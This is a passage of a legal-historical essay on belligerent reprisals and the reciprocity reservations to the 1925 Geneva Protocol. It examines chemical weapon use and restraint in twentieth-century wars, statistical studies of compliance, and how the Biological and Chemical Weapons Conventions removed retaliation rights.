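Long before 1925, armies could also answer violations with belligerent reprisals, which are acts that the laws of war normally forbid but that a state may commit to make an enemy stop its own violations. Greenwood (1989), in *The Twilight of the Law of Belligerent Reprisals*, calls reprisals one of the oldest means of enforcing the law of war and notes that lawyers had thought them indispensable until recently.

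*Reserving the objectionable* (Moir, 2024) lists the strict conditions that the British military manual of 2004 sets for a lawful reprisal. The enemy must have committed serious and clearly unlawful acts, and the reprisal must aim to make it obey the law again. The victim must first try other reasonable means and give reasonable notice. The reprisal must be public, proportionate to the violation and approved at the highest level of government, and it must stop when the enemy's violations stop.

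The compliance condition has none of these limits. Suppose B's artillery fires gas shells once, and B's government then apologises, punishes the officers responsible and takes steps to prevent a repeat. A reprisal by A would now be unlawful because B is obeying the law again. Under the French condition, A could still use gas on B, perhaps for the rest of the war.

In other ways a reprisal allows more than the French condition. It does not have to be the same kind of act as the violation, so a state might respond to the killing of prisoners by using a forbidden weapon on enemy troops. The French condition lifts only the Protocol's ban. If B violates the Protocol, A may use gas on B's army, but the other laws of war still apply, so A gains no right to attack a city full of civilians.

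Lawyers have disagreed over whether a state should follow the reprisal rules even after its release. In a January 1971 letter to Baxter, the Dutch scholar Frits Kalshoven (1971), author of a book on reprisals, was pleased that they both saw reciprocity as a feature of the obligation the reservations created, and as different from reprisal. Bunn, by contrast, thought the laws of war called for preliminary steps before retaliation even when a compliance condition had suspended the Protocol. Kalshoven and Baxter have the better argument on the wording, since a state that no longer owes a duty needs no excuse for not performing it. But Bunn's view would give a wrongly accused government a chance to answer before the other side retaliated.

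### Britain's statement on reprisals against civilians

Britain later combined the two ideas when it ratified Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions in 1998. Article 51(6) of this 1977 treaty on the protection of war victims prohibits reprisals against enemy civilians. Britain declared that it accepted this and related duties on the basis that its enemy would observe them too. If an enemy made serious and deliberate attacks on civilians, Britain would regard itself as entitled to take measures that the treaty otherwise prohibits.

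Britain's statement starts like a compliance condition but then adopts most of the limits on reprisals. Britain would act only to make the enemy stop, only after the enemy had ignored a formal warning, and only on a decision at the highest level of government. Its measures would be proportionate and would end when the violations ended. The statement covers violations by the "adverse party" but does not mention that party's allies.

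Moir argues that Britain could not validly make even this limited reservation, because it is incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose. Lawyers disagree about what follows if he is right. Britain might remain bound by the ban on reprisals as if it had never made the statement, or it might not count as a party to the treaty.

A government could defend the French condition by treating the gas ban as a bargain between states. That defence is much harder to make for Britain's reservation to Article 51(6). A state considers reprisals only after an enemy has broken the law, so a ban on reprisals matters only in the situation where Britain reserved the freedom to take them.

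### The people who pay

The main objection to all of these rules is that retaliation falls on the wrong people. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia raised this objection in its *Kupreškić* judgment of 2000, which Moir quotes at length. The people who ordered the original violation are usually unknown or out of reach, so the reprisal hits others, who may share nothing with them except nationality and allegiance to the same rulers. The British manual accepts that reprisals mostly make innocent people suffer and calls them an extreme measure for that reason. The ally clause extends the problem by allowing A to gas soldiers whose own government never used gas, and it does not protect civilians downwind of them.

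The traditional reply is that the threat of retaliation protects more people than carrying it out harms. Colonel Draper, a British authority on the laws of war, thought that fear of reprisals had done more to secure respect for the law than reprisals themselves. A soldier in 1940 whose life depended on the enemy's restraint would probably have wanted his own side to keep the means to retaliate.

The British lawyer Françoise Hampson challenges the objection more directly, arguing that the victims of a reprisal are both innocent individuals and members of a community that shares responsibility for what their state does. Moir rightly answers that this reasoning would also justify reprisals against the wounded and prisoners of war, which states have rejected and the law forbids. Hampson's argument is also weak for conscripts and people living under a dictatorship, who have little say in what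 their state does.

The argument from deterrence is better, but it is hard to show that a violation would have happened without the threat. Moir reports wide agreement that reprisals, once carried out, are more likely to lead to escalation than compliance. In the Second World War, Germany and Britain each justified their growing bombing of the other's cities as reprisal. A government accused of a violation usually denies it and then treats the enemy's response as a new violation that deserves a reply.

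The deterrence argument supports a threat that a state hopes never to carry out. Once B has used gas, the threat has failed, and A can justify using gas in return only by what that will prevent next. The rules on reprisal require A to consider this, but the French condition does not. France could have kept most of the threat while promising to obey the ban again as soon as the enemy stopped using gas.

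The objection is weakest when A replies against the army that used gas. Those soldiers are already lawful targets for shells and bullets, and a reply in kind takes away the advantage their side gained by breaking the rule. The objection is strongest against the ally clause, which can be justified only if B can restrain C. A powerful state that leads a coalition can usually restrain its allies, but the French condition exposes soldiers to gas on the same terms when their state is small and fights beside a great power it usually cannot restrain.

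## What kept gas off some battlefields and not others

The deterrence argument for the compliance condition assumes that armies will not use gas first if they expect gas in return. Several wars after 1925 help test this assumption, because at least one side in each had gas.

| State with gas | Opponent | Could the opponent reply in kind? | Did the state use gas? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy (party, no conditions) | Ethiopia (party, no conditions), 1935–36 | No | Yes |
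| Japan (not a party) | China (party, no conditions), 1937–45 | No | Yes |
| Japan (not a party) | United States (not a party), 1941–45 | Yes | In isolated incidents |
| Germany (party, no conditions) | Britain (party, both conditions), 1939–45 | Yes | No |
| Germany (party, no conditions) | Soviet Union (party, both conditions), 1941–45 | Yes | In local attacks only |
| Egypt (party, no conditions) | Royalists in Yemen (not a state), 1963–67 | No | Yes |
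| Iraq (party, both conditions) | Iran (party, no conditions), 1980–88 | Not at first | Yes |

Every state that used gas widely did so against an opponent that could not retaliate with gas. States' legal obligations show no such pattern. Italy and Egypt used gas despite having promised unconditionally not to, while Japan and the United States mostly did not use it against each other, although the Protocol did not oblige them to refrain.

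### Ethiopia and China

Italy invaded Ethiopia in October 1935, and Mussolini authorised gas before the month ended. From December, Italian aircraft dropped mustard gas bombs, and later they sprayed the gas on troops, villages and livestock. Ethiopia had no gas and, as the political scientist James Morrow notes in *The Laws of War as an International Institution* (2009), too few aeroplanes to answer Italy's bombing of civilians.

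Italy defended itself at the League of Nations by claiming a right of reprisal. It accused the Ethiopians of using expanding bullets and killing prisoners, among them a captured Italian airman. The claim was legally arguable, but the timing undermines it, because Mussolini had authorized the use of gas about two months before the airman died. Italy also kept using gas until it had nearly won, which looks much more like an attempt to win the war than to make Ethiopia obey the law. On any reading of the Protocol, Italy's attacks released Ethiopia from its own promise not to use gas, but Ethiopia had no gas to use.

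Japan began using gas in China in 1937. Morrow lists this among the cases in which the first state to break a rule stood to gain even if its victim retaliated, because China had no chemical weapons to match Japan's. American forces had chemical weapons, and Japanese troops used gas against them only in isolated incidents.

The same Japanese government fought both wars, and the Protocol bound it in neither. This is the clearest comparison available, and it favours fear of retaliation as the explanation. It is imperfect because the fighting also differed. The Americans often cut off supplies to Japanese island garrisons, and gas shells would have had to come by sea.

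President Roosevelt tried to extend this protection to China. In June 1942 he warned Japan that the United States would retaliate if Japan kept using gas against China or any other ally. Japanese units continued to use gas in China, and the United States did not retaliate.

### Europe, 1939–45

In September 1939 Britain and France declared they would observe the Protocol and asked Germany to do the same. Germany agreed, but reserved the right to act freely if its enemies broke the ban. In effect, it claimed the compliance condition it had left out when it joined ten years earlier.

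An incident in Poland that month could have ended the arrangement. Mustard gas, apparently from a Polish mine, killed and injured German engineers clearing an obstacle near Jasło. Germany publicised the incident but did not reply with gas. It had little reason to, since it was already beating Poland and a gas war would have brought in Britain and France.

Britain came closer to breaking the ban in June 1940, when it expected a German invasion. General Sir John Dill, the head of the British Army, proposed spraying mustard gas on German troops as they landed. Germany had not used gas on anyone, so Britain's conditions did not release it from the ban. Officers on Dill's staff objected that Britain would lose the moral advantage of keeping its word and invite retaliation against its crowded cities. Dill dropped the idea, but Churchill supported it, and the armed forces prepared aircraft and gas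 for use on the beaches. The Germans never landed, so nobody knows whether Churchill would have given the order.

In May 1942 Churchill announced that if Germany used gas on Soviet forces without provocation, Britain would respond as if Germany had used it on Britain. The wording of the compliance condition mattered more for this threat than for any other in the war, because it released Britain from its obligation not to use gas even when another state was the victim, though Churchill would probably have made the threat without that wording.

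Germany did not use gas as a general weapon on the eastern front. But according to Soviet and later accounts, German troops used toxic smoke or gas on soldiers and civilians sheltering in quarries near Kerch, in Crimea, in 1942. Britain did not carry out its threat to retaliate with gas.

Germany was also producing tabun, a nerve agent the Allies lacked and one far deadlier than mustard gas. According to post-war testimony, the chemist Otto Ambros told Hitler in 1943 that the Allies could probably make such agents too. They could not, so Germany may have been deterred partly by a mistaken belief.

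In July 1944, with German flying bombs hitting London, Churchill asked his military chiefs to study the use of gas against Germany. He didn't treat Britain's treaty promise as an obstacle, and he told them to leave morality out of it, arguing that everybody had used gas in the previous war. The planners replied that gas would hamper the Allied armies in Normandy and bring retaliation on British cities. Churchill was not convinced but gave way, complaining that he could not prevail against the parsons and the warriors at the same time.

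### Yemen and Iran

Egypt sent troops to Yemen in the 1960s to defend a new republican government against royalist forces. Its aircraft dropped gas on royalist villages from 1963, with the heaviest attacks in 1967. Yemen had not joined the Protocol, and on Zanders's reading the Protocol did not bind Egypt in its conduct toward the royalists, because they were not a state. Egypt still denied using gas. Red Cross doctors who examined victims in 1967 found evidence that it had, but the UN Secretary-General, U Thant, said the facts were in dispute and he had no means of establishing them.

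Iraq used gas on a much larger scale in its war with Iran. Morrow dates Iraq's first serious violation to October 1983, three years into the war, when Iranian forces were gaining ground. Iraq started with mustard gas and later added nerve agents. Iraqi chemical weapons killed or injured around 100,000 Iranian soldiers.

Morrow looked for wars in which a state first broke a rule after at least a year of fighting and then broke it seriously. He found nine cases, of which Iraq's best fits the common idea that a losing side breaks the rules to avoid defeat. But the fighting was still along the border, and Iraq was not close to collapse.

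Iran began a chemical weapons programme during the Iran–Iraq War but never retaliated on a scale comparable to Iraq's attacks. Iranian leaders have attributed this to their religious objections to such weapons. Iran's lack of usable stocks for most of the war explains it about as well.

Iraq attached both conditions when it joined the Geneva Protocol in 1931. Neither freed it to use gas in its war with Iran, because Iran was also a party and had not used gas when Iraq started using it. In July 1988 the Iraqi foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, admitted that Iraq had used chemical weapons and claimed that Iran had used them first.

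### Accusations and the UN investigators

Aziz did not have to prove his claim to anyone. A government can also be honestly wrong. In 1981 the United States accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using toxins in Laos, Cambodia and Afghanistan, partly on the evidence of yellow spots on leaves. UN experts could not reach most of the sites and could neither confirm nor reject the charge. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues later argued that the spots were bee droppings, but the United States never withdrew the accusation. If the two countries had been at war, the American reservation would have allowed the United States to respond with chemical weapons on the basis of that accusation.

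Accidents create a similar danger. In December 1943 German bombers sank an American ship in the Italian port of Bari. The ship was secretly carrying mustard gas bombs in case the Allies needed to retaliate, and the gas killed dozens of people. The Allies kept the cause quiet, partly because they feared Germany would think they were about to start a gas war.

Investigators had better access in Iran. Secretary-General Javier Pérez de Cuéllar sent four specialists there in March 1984 on his own authority, and they found evidence of mustard gas and tabun. Further missions followed, and in November 1987 the General Assembly turned the practice into a standing procedure, now known as the Secretary-General's Mechanism. Any UN member can report a suspected use of chemical or biological weapons. The Secretary-General can then send experts to take samples, examine victims and interview witnesses, and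 he reports the results to all members. The Security Council endorsed such investigations in August 1988, as the war was ending.

Iraq's use of gas increased even after the 1984 report established the facts. The Security Council condemned the use of chemical weapons that year without naming a culprit. It named Iraq in 1986 but imposed no penalty.

The mechanism is also poorly suited to a compliance condition. Experts normally need a government's cooperation to work in its country, and their findings take weeks or months, while an army under gas attack wants to reply in days. In 2013 a UN team confirmed that somebody had used sarin, a nerve agent, near Damascus, but its mandate did not allow it to say who. A state has to know who used the gas before it can claim to be released.

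### Four explanations of restraint

If fear of retaliation explains restraint, states should use gas on enemies that cannot retaliate in kind and avoid using it on those that can, whatever treaties they have joined. The table above fits this well, but the theory explains 1945 less well. Japan had almost no means of gassing American cities, yet the United States took Iwo Jima and Okinawa without using gas, despite heavy casualties. Hitler had little left to lose in the last months of the war and still did not use his nerve agents. Britain and Germany also attacked each other's cities and merchant ships, although each could retaliate in kind.

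In *Cooperation under Fire* (1995), the political scientist Jeffrey Legro compared these Anglo-German cases and attributed the differences to what each military was used to and prepared for. On this view, an army that has built gas into its plans will press to use it, while one that regards gas as a nuisance will find reasons not to, even against a weak enemy. The German army relied on fast advances and on horses for much of its transport, and gas would have contaminated ground it wanted to cross. The reply Churchill's planners gave in 1944 also fits this view. But the other causes partly shape an army's preparations. Generals may neglect gas because they expect retaliation or because their government has renounced first use. Iraq built much of its capacity for gas warfare during its war with Iran, when it needed it.

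Richard Price argued in *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997) that governments and publics came to see gas as a uniquely illegitimate weapon. If so, we would expect states that use gas to hide it or make excuses, and to feel less restraint towards people they regard as uncivilised. Egypt's denials, Italy's claim of reprisal and its choice of Ethiopians as victims all fit this. Stigma can also explain why the United States did not use gas in the Pacific, which deterrence cannot. It is a poor explanation for Nazi Germany, which murdered enormous numbers of people with gas in extermination camps while its army mostly avoided using it at the front.

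The economist Thomas Schelling, in *Arms and Influence* (1966), stressed that "no gas" is a simple rule. A rule allowing some gas would raise questions about how much, where and against whom, whereas both sides can see at once whether anybody has used gas at all. On this view, restraint should either hold completely or collapse completely. That can explain why the ban survived when limits on bombing did not, but Italy and Iraq used gas despite the clear rule. The all-or-nothing prediction also fails for small breaches, since neither Jasło nor Kerch led to a gas war.

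Schelling's point probably works best combined with retaliation, because a threat to retaliate deters more reliably when both sides know exactly what will trigger it.

### What the statistics show

Morrow has tried to measure how far reciprocity explains compliance with the laws of war in general. His data cover all wars between states from the Boxer Rebellion in 1900 to the Gulf War in 1991. He and Hyeran Jo divided each war into pairs of states that fought each other, and merged states that fought under a single command. For each pair, they scored how each side treated the other on nine subjects, including prisoners, civilians, bombing, and chemical and biological weapons. The scores reflect how serious and how frequent the violations were. Morrow then grouped them into four levels, from full compliance to noncompliance.

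He left declarations of war out of the main analysis because they concern only the start of a war. In the 947 cases on the other eight subjects that were coded from evidence, states complied fully in 41 per cent, largely in 32 per cent and poorly in 21 per cent, and ignored the rules in 6 per cent.

Of all the subjects, compliance was best on chemical and biological weapons and worst on the treatment of civilians. Morrow could judge the use of gas and germs for 102 pairs of enemies. Neither side used any in 79 pairs, one side did in 14, and both did in nine. When violations occurred, the two sides' conduct differed more, on average, than on any other subject. This fits the case histories, in which usually only one side used gas.

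Morrow explains the ranking by who is able to break each rule. Any soldier can shoot a prisoner, but nobody can fire a gas shell unless the command has issued it. A gas attack is therefore likely to be a decision by the enemy's leaders, and the side attacked can respond to it as such. Crimes by individual soldiers against prisoners and civilians can set off retaliation that neither government intended.

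He also found little evidence that states responded to violations in one area by retaliating in another. This helps explain how the gas ban survived while both sides in Europe were bombing cities.

Opposing sides were at the same level of compliance in 580 of 1,066 cases, and more than one level apart in only 76. This alone does not prove that they were responding to each other. An ordinary regression also exaggerates the link between the two sides' conduct if each affects the other. Morrow's technical companion chapter therefore repeats the test, replacing the enemy's actual conduct with an estimate calculated from other facts about the war. The link remained, and was roughly twice as strong when both sides had ratified the relevant treaty.

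Morrow's 2007 article *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* reported that ratification improved the conduct of democracies but not of other states. His 2014 book *Order within Anarchy* developed the argument and concluded that joint ratification strengthens both reciprocity and compliance.

Joint ratification affects compliance much less than it affects reciprocity. Before any statistical controls, serious violations occurred in 23 per cent of cases when both sides had ratified and 30 per cent otherwise. Morrow also looked at gas, ceasefires, war at sea and bombing, the four subjects on which soldiers cannot easily break the rules without orders. On these, both sides complied fully in 57 per cent of pairs in which both had ratified and 37 per cent of pairs in which neither had.

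The comparison is misleading because these states never had a treaty on bombing in force that they could join, so all 80 bombing pairs fall into the group without ratification. Removing them from Morrow's counts leaves 39 pairs in that group. Both sides complied fully in 24 of these, or 62 per cent, so the advantage of joint ratification disappears. His regressions control for the subject, so his main result does not depend on this comparison.

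Pairs of states had the worst record when only one side had ratified, with more violations and a wider gap between the two sides. Morrow infers that one-sided restraint is not a good thing. This supports the reasoning behind the participation condition, but the pattern may exist only because states that refuse to ratify often intend to behave badly.

Reservations had a small effect on violations. Non-democracies committed somewhat more violations if they had attached a reservation. Democracies with reservations committed slightly fewer, though the difference could be due to chance. Morrow thinks that non-democracies use reservations to signal that they will not fully comply, while democracies use them to clarify particular points. The test covers all kinds of reservations to many treaties, so it cannot isolate the effect of the French formula on gas.

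In *Gaming the Laws of War*, a review of the 2014 book, the law professor Adam Chilton thinks Germany's treatment of prisoners in the Second World War illustrates the argument best. About 4 per cent of captured soldiers from the Western powers died in German camps, compared with 57 per cent of Soviet prisoners. Germany and the Western powers had ratified the relevant treaties, and the Soviet Union had not. But Germany was also fighting a racial war of extermination in the east, and the missing ratification can hardly explain three million deaths. The Soviet Union was a party to the gas ban, and Germany generally did not gas Soviet troops in the field. Joint ratification would explain that, but so would the Soviet stockpile of gas.

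### The study that found no effect

Valentino, Huth and Croco (2006) reached a much more negative conclusion about treaties in *Covenants Without the Sword*. They estimated how many enemy civilians each side intentionally killed in all wars between states from 1900 to 2003, and used regression to compare states that had joined the Hague or Geneva Conventions with states that had not. They found no evidence that members killed fewer civilians, even when the member was a democracy or both sides had joined. The result remained when they excluded either the two world wars or occupations.

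How many civilians states killed depended on their strategy. States killed more in wars of attrition, campaigns against guerrillas, long wars and wars for expansive aims. Valentino and his co-authors think that governments target civilians when they expect this to force an early surrender or damage the enemy's war production.

This conflicts with Morrow on democracies but is less relevant to gas. Both studies find that civilians fare badly. A theory based on reciprocity would predict that treaties protect civilians poorly, because they are the group least able to retaliate. The strategic explanation also fits gas, which Italy, Japan and Iraq all used when they expected a military advantage at little risk.

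### What the data cannot separate

The 79 pairs in which nobody used gas cover very different situations, so the total may overstate the ban's success. Morrow assumed that any state could have produced chemical weapons, even if it had none, so a small state that never thought of using gas counts as complying in the same way as Germany in 1944. He also counted a state as complying if the specialist histories mentioned no use. He accepts that when both sides comply, the data cannot show whether they feared retaliation or would have held back anyway.

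The scores cover a whole war, so they do not show who responded to whom. Morrow also collected the dates of first violations. He estimates that after one side committed a violation, the chance that the other would commit one within five days was about five in six, though he cautions that these were not necessarily reprisals. Two armies may both start killing prisoners in the first week for separate reasons.

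States also choose which treaties to join, and if governments mostly ratify rules they already mean to keep, members will behave better than non-members even when the treaty changes nothing. The political scientist Beth Simmons points out that comparing the two groups can also understate a treaty's influence, because states outside it may adopt its rules. The United States did so with gas in the Second World War, and if a data set lists it as an unbound state, its restraint will look like evidence against the Protocol's influence.

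Only 23 pairs involved any use of gas or germs, which is too few to sort by type of reservation. No statistical study of these wars could show whether a compliance condition deterred the use of gas better than an unconditional promise backed by the same stockpile.

### Threat or legal condition

Between states that had gas, the threat of retaliation was the main restraint, and reciprocity reservations did little by themselves. Germany had attached no reservation to the Geneva Protocol but still claimed a right to reply in kind in 1939. Roosevelt threatened retaliation even though the United States was not a party to the treaty. Britain in 1942 and Iraq in 1988 came closest to relying on their reservations, but Britain never acted on its reservation, and Iraq made its claim years after it had started the gas war.

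The ban itself probably contributed more than the conditions attached to it. It gave both sides in Europe a definite rule to promise each other in September 1939, and it gave Dill's officers an argument against using gas on the beaches. They also argued from the risk of retaliation, and the record does not show which argument persuaded him. The evidence that the law had an effect of its own is weakest where the victim was defenceless. Ethiopia, Iran and their enemies were all parties to the treaty, but neither the treaty nor its conditions protected Ethiopia or Iran.

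## Treaties that allow no reservations

In the wars after the 1925 Geneva Protocol, armies that had gas mostly did not use it when the enemy could retaliate with gas. Later treaties removed the means of retaliation. A state that joins the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 or the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 gives up the weapons it bans, and cannot keep some in case a rival stays out or cheats.

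### Why the French conditions do not fit a possession ban

A state can observe a use ban toward some enemies and not others, but it cannot do this with a possession ban. Suppose A and B join a treaty and C does not. If A keeps gas shells for a war with C, it could also use them against B, and B cannot tell which enemy they are meant for. B will want its own shells, and so will its neighbours. A participation condition in a possession ban would therefore work much like the Hague clause of 1899, since one state outside the treaty could bring the weapon back for everybody.

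A compliance condition fails for a different reason. Under a use ban, a state released by another's violation can retaliate the next day with weapons it already holds, but under a possession ban it has none. It must rebuild factories, make the agent, fill shells and train troops, which takes months at best. Ethiopia's release in 1935 was worthless because it too had nothing to retaliate with. A state could shorten the delay by keeping plants and trained crews ready, but its rivals would reasonably take that as preparation to break the treaty.

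Zanders finds an early form of this argument in the debates of 1925. The delegates saw that only a ban on development and production would remove the threat for everybody, but their conference had no mandate for disarmament.

If one state cheats on a possession ban, the states that comply are left without the banned weapon. Whether that is acceptable depends on how soon they would discover the cheating and how else they could respond.

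### Germ weapons: an absolute promise without inspectors

Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention obliges each party "never in any circumstances" to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain germ or toxin weapons. The parties also had to destroy existing stocks, or turn them to peaceful use, within nine months after the treaty took effect.

The Biological Weapons Convention has no article on reservations, so the only test is whether a reservation is compatible with its object and purpose. A reservation of the right to keep a stock for retaliation would plainly fail that test. Milder reservations were allowed. When Switzerland ratified in 1976, for example, it reserved its duties as a neutral state and the right to decide which equipment counts as designed for germ warfare.

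Reservations to the older Geneva Protocol created a larger gap. Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention does not mention use, because the negotiators thought the Protocol already dealt with it. Yet many parties to the convention had reservations to the Protocol that allowed them to retaliate in kind against a germ attack. Such a state could argue that it had no right to own germ weapons but kept a right to use them on a violator. According to the United Nations Treaty Series, Ireland withdrew its Geneva reservations with effect from 10 February 1972, two months before the convention opened for signature. Most other states with such reservations took much longer. In 1996 the parties agreed that any use of germ weapons would violate Article I.

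The Biological Weapons Convention put very little in place of retaliation. It has no inspectors. A party that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where five states have a veto. Only Russia has done so, in 2022, with a charge about Ukraine that found little support. The Soviet Union, one of the treaty's three depositary governments, ran a huge secret germ weapons programme throughout its membership. The United States had already destroyed its own germ weapons. It could bear the risk that others would cheat because it had nuclear weapons, which a small state with a cheating neighbour would not have.

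### The chemical treaty and its annexes

The Chemical Weapons Convention begins with nearly the same words, "never under any circumstances", but bans more. Under Article I, a party may not make, hold, transfer or use chemical weapons, prepare its forces to use them, or help anyone else do so. It must destroy its stocks and the factories that made them. It also promises not to use riot control agents, such as tear gas, as a method of warfare, which settles for its parties a dispute that had run since 1930.

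The ban on use holds under any circumstances, which removes both French conditions. A party may not use gas on a state outside the treaty or on an enemy that has just used gas. Zanders says the form of the commitment also changed, because the parties to the Protocol made pledges to each other, while each party to the later conventions commits itself separately.

Article XXII of the Chemical Weapons Convention forbids all reservations to the articles. But a state may attach a reservation to the annexes if the reservation is compatible with the treaty's object and purpose. The annexes contain the lists of controlled chemicals and the detailed procedures for inspectors, and a government might have difficulty with one paragraph there without harming the treaty.

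Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties would allow a party to suspend the ban after another party's breach, such as secret rearmament, but any rules on breach in the treaty itself take precedence. The Chemical Weapons Convention has such rules in Article XII. These rules and the words "under any circumstances" in its ban make a right to suspend very hard to defend.

Later weapons bans copied the pattern:

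| Treaty | What a party gives up | Rule on reservations |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons, 1972 | Making and holding; use by later agreement | None written |
| Chemical weapons, 1993 | Making, holding and use | Forbidden for the articles; limited for the annexes |
| Anti-personnel mines, 1997 | Making, holding and use | Forbidden (Article 19) |
| Cluster munitions, 2008 | Making, holding and use | Forbidden (Article 19) |
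| Nuclear weapons, 2017 | Making, holding, use and threats of use | Forbidden (Article 16) |

Article 21 of the cluster munitions treaty lets a party's soldiers fight beside allies that never joined and might use cluster bombs, as long as the soldiers do not use the bombs themselves or expressly ask for them when the choice of weapon is theirs. The Geneva reservations had dealt with coalitions by giving states more freedom to use the weapon. The nuclear treaty is the most restrictive, since it also forbids threats to use nuclear weapons, on which deterrence rests.

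### What took the place of retaliation

The chemical treaty set up the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague to run it. A state must declare its stocks and weapons factories within 30 days of becoming bound by the treaty. Inspectors check the declaration, watch the weapons being destroyed and visit ordinary chemical plants that could make weapons ingredients. By 2023 the parties had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared, about 72,000 tonnes, with the United States finishing last.

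A party that suspects another of hiding something can also demand a challenge inspection at any site, on a few hours' notice. Only a three-quarters vote of the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection. No party used this power in the treaty's first 25 years, though it looks like the treaty's strongest tool. Governments seem to have feared that a search would find nothing, or that the other party would demand one in return.

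Routine inspection depends on money. Britain welcomed a return to 241 industry inspections in the OPCW's 2027 budget in its *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, which the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero published in November 2026. But Homeland Security News Wire's *Chemical Security Is National Security* reports that the OPCW's head, Sabrina Dallafior, warned diplomats in October 2026 that the organization was running out of cash. Parties, above all the United States, had not paid their dues on time.

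Under Article X of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a party that believes it has been attacked with chemical weapons can ask for protective equipment, medical treatment and advice. The Director-General must open an investigation within 24 hours and report within 72, though he or she may extend that deadline. These deadlines are short enough to matter to an army in the field, but actual inquiries have been far slower. The OPCW took until January 2023 to name the Syrian air force as responsible for a chlorine attack on the town of Douma in April 2018.

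The trade rules apply the idea behind the participation condition to benefits. Parties may transfer the most dangerous chemicals only to one another. Since April 2000 the same has held for a second list, which includes thiodiglycol, used to make both ballpoint ink and mustard gas. For a third list of common industrial chemicals, a buyer outside the treaty must certify peaceful use. A party must observe the weapons ban toward every state, but it can trade freely only with other parties. An outsider gains no security from staying out, because it may now be the only state in its region with gas and a damaged chemical trade. Some governments still stay out because they want to keep the gas.

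The treaty also does not change the rules on any other form of force. A state attacked with gas may defend itself with aircraft and artillery, and a nuclear power may threaten nuclear retaliation. This suits strong states much better than weak ones. A country in Ethiopia's position has to rely on inspection and outside help because its own weapons are not enough, and both depend on what other states are willing to do.

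### How the United States gave up its conditions

President Nixon renounced germ weapons in 1969 without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. His advisers saw little military use in weapons that act slowly and can spread to the side that uses them, and the country had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. The Senate later approved the Biological Weapons Convention together with the Geneva Protocol, so from 1975 the United States was bound unconditionally on germ weapons but only conditionally on gas.

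The United States at first wanted a participation condition for the chemical weapons treaty. President George H. W. Bush told the UN General Assembly in September 1989 that the United States would destroy 98 per cent of its chemical weapons within eight years of a treaty, if the Soviet Union joined. It would destroy the last 2 per cent, about 500 tons, only when every state able to make chemical weapons had joined. Countries without chemical weapons objected that the treaty would leave the great powers armed with them for as long as any state held out, and a hold-out could cite the American reserve as a reason to wait.

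Bush gave up the plan in May 1991. He promised to destroy the whole stock within ten years of the treaty taking effect, and to renounce any use of gas from that date, even in retaliation. The Gulf War had ended less than three months earlier. American commanders had faced an Iraqi army with large stocks of gas and had planned to respond to a gas attack with other weapons, but Iraq did not use gas on their forces. Iraq's reasons are disputed, but the episode made a gas reserve look unnecessary for a country with such a large military advantage without one.

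The Chemical Weapons Convention needed ratification by any 65 states and was due to take effect on 29 April 1997, whether or not the United States had joined. The Senate debated it that month with a list of 33 conditions. Senators had agreed on 28 and voted separately on the other five, two of which would have made American membership depend on what rival states did. One would have required the President to certify, before ratifying, that Russia had ratified and was keeping its earlier promises to destroy its stocks. The other would have set a similar test for states with chemical weapons programmes, including Iraq, Libya, Syria and North Korea.

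Senator Jesse Helms, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, and several former defence secretaries opposed joining first. They argued that the states most likely to use gas would stay out or join and cheat, so the United States would be giving up its means of retaliation in return for a promise from countries that had never been a danger. They also feared that the articles on assistance and trade would oblige the United States to share chemical technology with Iran.

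Supporters, led by Senators Joseph Biden and Richard Lugar, answered that a 1985 law already required the army to destroy nearly all of its chemical weapons, so staying out would preserve very little of the deterrent. They argued that the United States would lose its seat on the Executive Council and its place on the inspection teams, and that American chemical firms would face the trade limits meant for countries outside the treaty. They also said that waiting for Iraq and Libya to join would let those governments decide when American policy could change.

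The Senate struck out the Russian condition by 66 votes to 34 and the wider one by 71 to 29, then approved the treaty by 74 to 26. President Clinton had written to the majority leader, Trent Lott, that he would be prepared to withdraw if other parties misused the two disputed articles. The United States ratified on 25 April.

Later events suggest the supporters were right not to wait. China ratified on the same day as the United States, and Russia and Iran followed in November. Libya joined in 2004, Iraq in 2009 and Syria in 2013. North Korea has never joined, so under the wider condition the United States would still be outside the treaty. Helms was right about cheating, but the gas reserve he wanted to keep would have been a poor answer to it, because no party has since used gas on American troops.

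Some of the conditions that the Senate did attach are in tension with Article XXII. One required the President to inform the other parties that the Senate reserves the right to approve treaties subject to reservations, whatever Article XXII provides. Another banned sending samples taken in the United States to foreign laboratories. The government included this ban in its ratification as a condition on an annex, where Article XXII's looser rule applies, and the ban can be defended as a limit on procedure.

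The law that Congress passed in 1998 to carry out the treaty is harder to reconcile with it. The law lets the President refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, a right the treaty gives no party. A national law does not change a state's obligations under a treaty, so a refusal would be a breach. But a rival could copy the exception, and challenge inspections would then be of little use to anyone.

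### Withdrawing the Geneva reservations

The new conventions left the old reservations in force, because a reservation belongs to the treaty to which a state attached it. Governments had to withdraw them one at a time by writing to France. Those that did so include:

| State | Year | What it withdrew |
|---|---|---|
| Ireland | 1972 | Everything |
| Australia | 1986 | Everything |
| Britain | 1992 | The right to reply with germ weapons |
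| France | 1996 | Everything |
| Russia | 2001 | Everything |
| South Korea | 2002 | The right to reply with germ weapons |
| Britain | 2002 | Everything that remained |
| Portugal | 2002 | Everything |

The partial withdrawals came in the same order as the treaties, with germ weapons first. According to a note from the Secretary-General to the UN General Assembly, the three withdrawals of 2002 all came within about three months.

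The withdrawals then stopped. In *The Geneva Protocol of 1925* (2013), a paper published by the OPCW, Armenia, Belarus, Iran, Russia and South Africa complained that no state had withdrawn a reservation since. They argued that a party to the Chemical Weapons Convention contradicts its own obligations by keeping a right to retaliate with gas. Every review conference of the Biological Weapons Convention since 1991, except the one in 2001–02, had called by consensus for states to withdraw their reservations.

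NTI's *Geneva Protocol* page lists 23 states that still hold reservations, including Iraq, Libya, Syria and Vietnam as well as the larger powers. The list may be out of date, because the page still shows Andorra and Honduras as outside the Protocol. It also doesn't separate full reservations from those that now cover only gas, like the American and South Korean ones.

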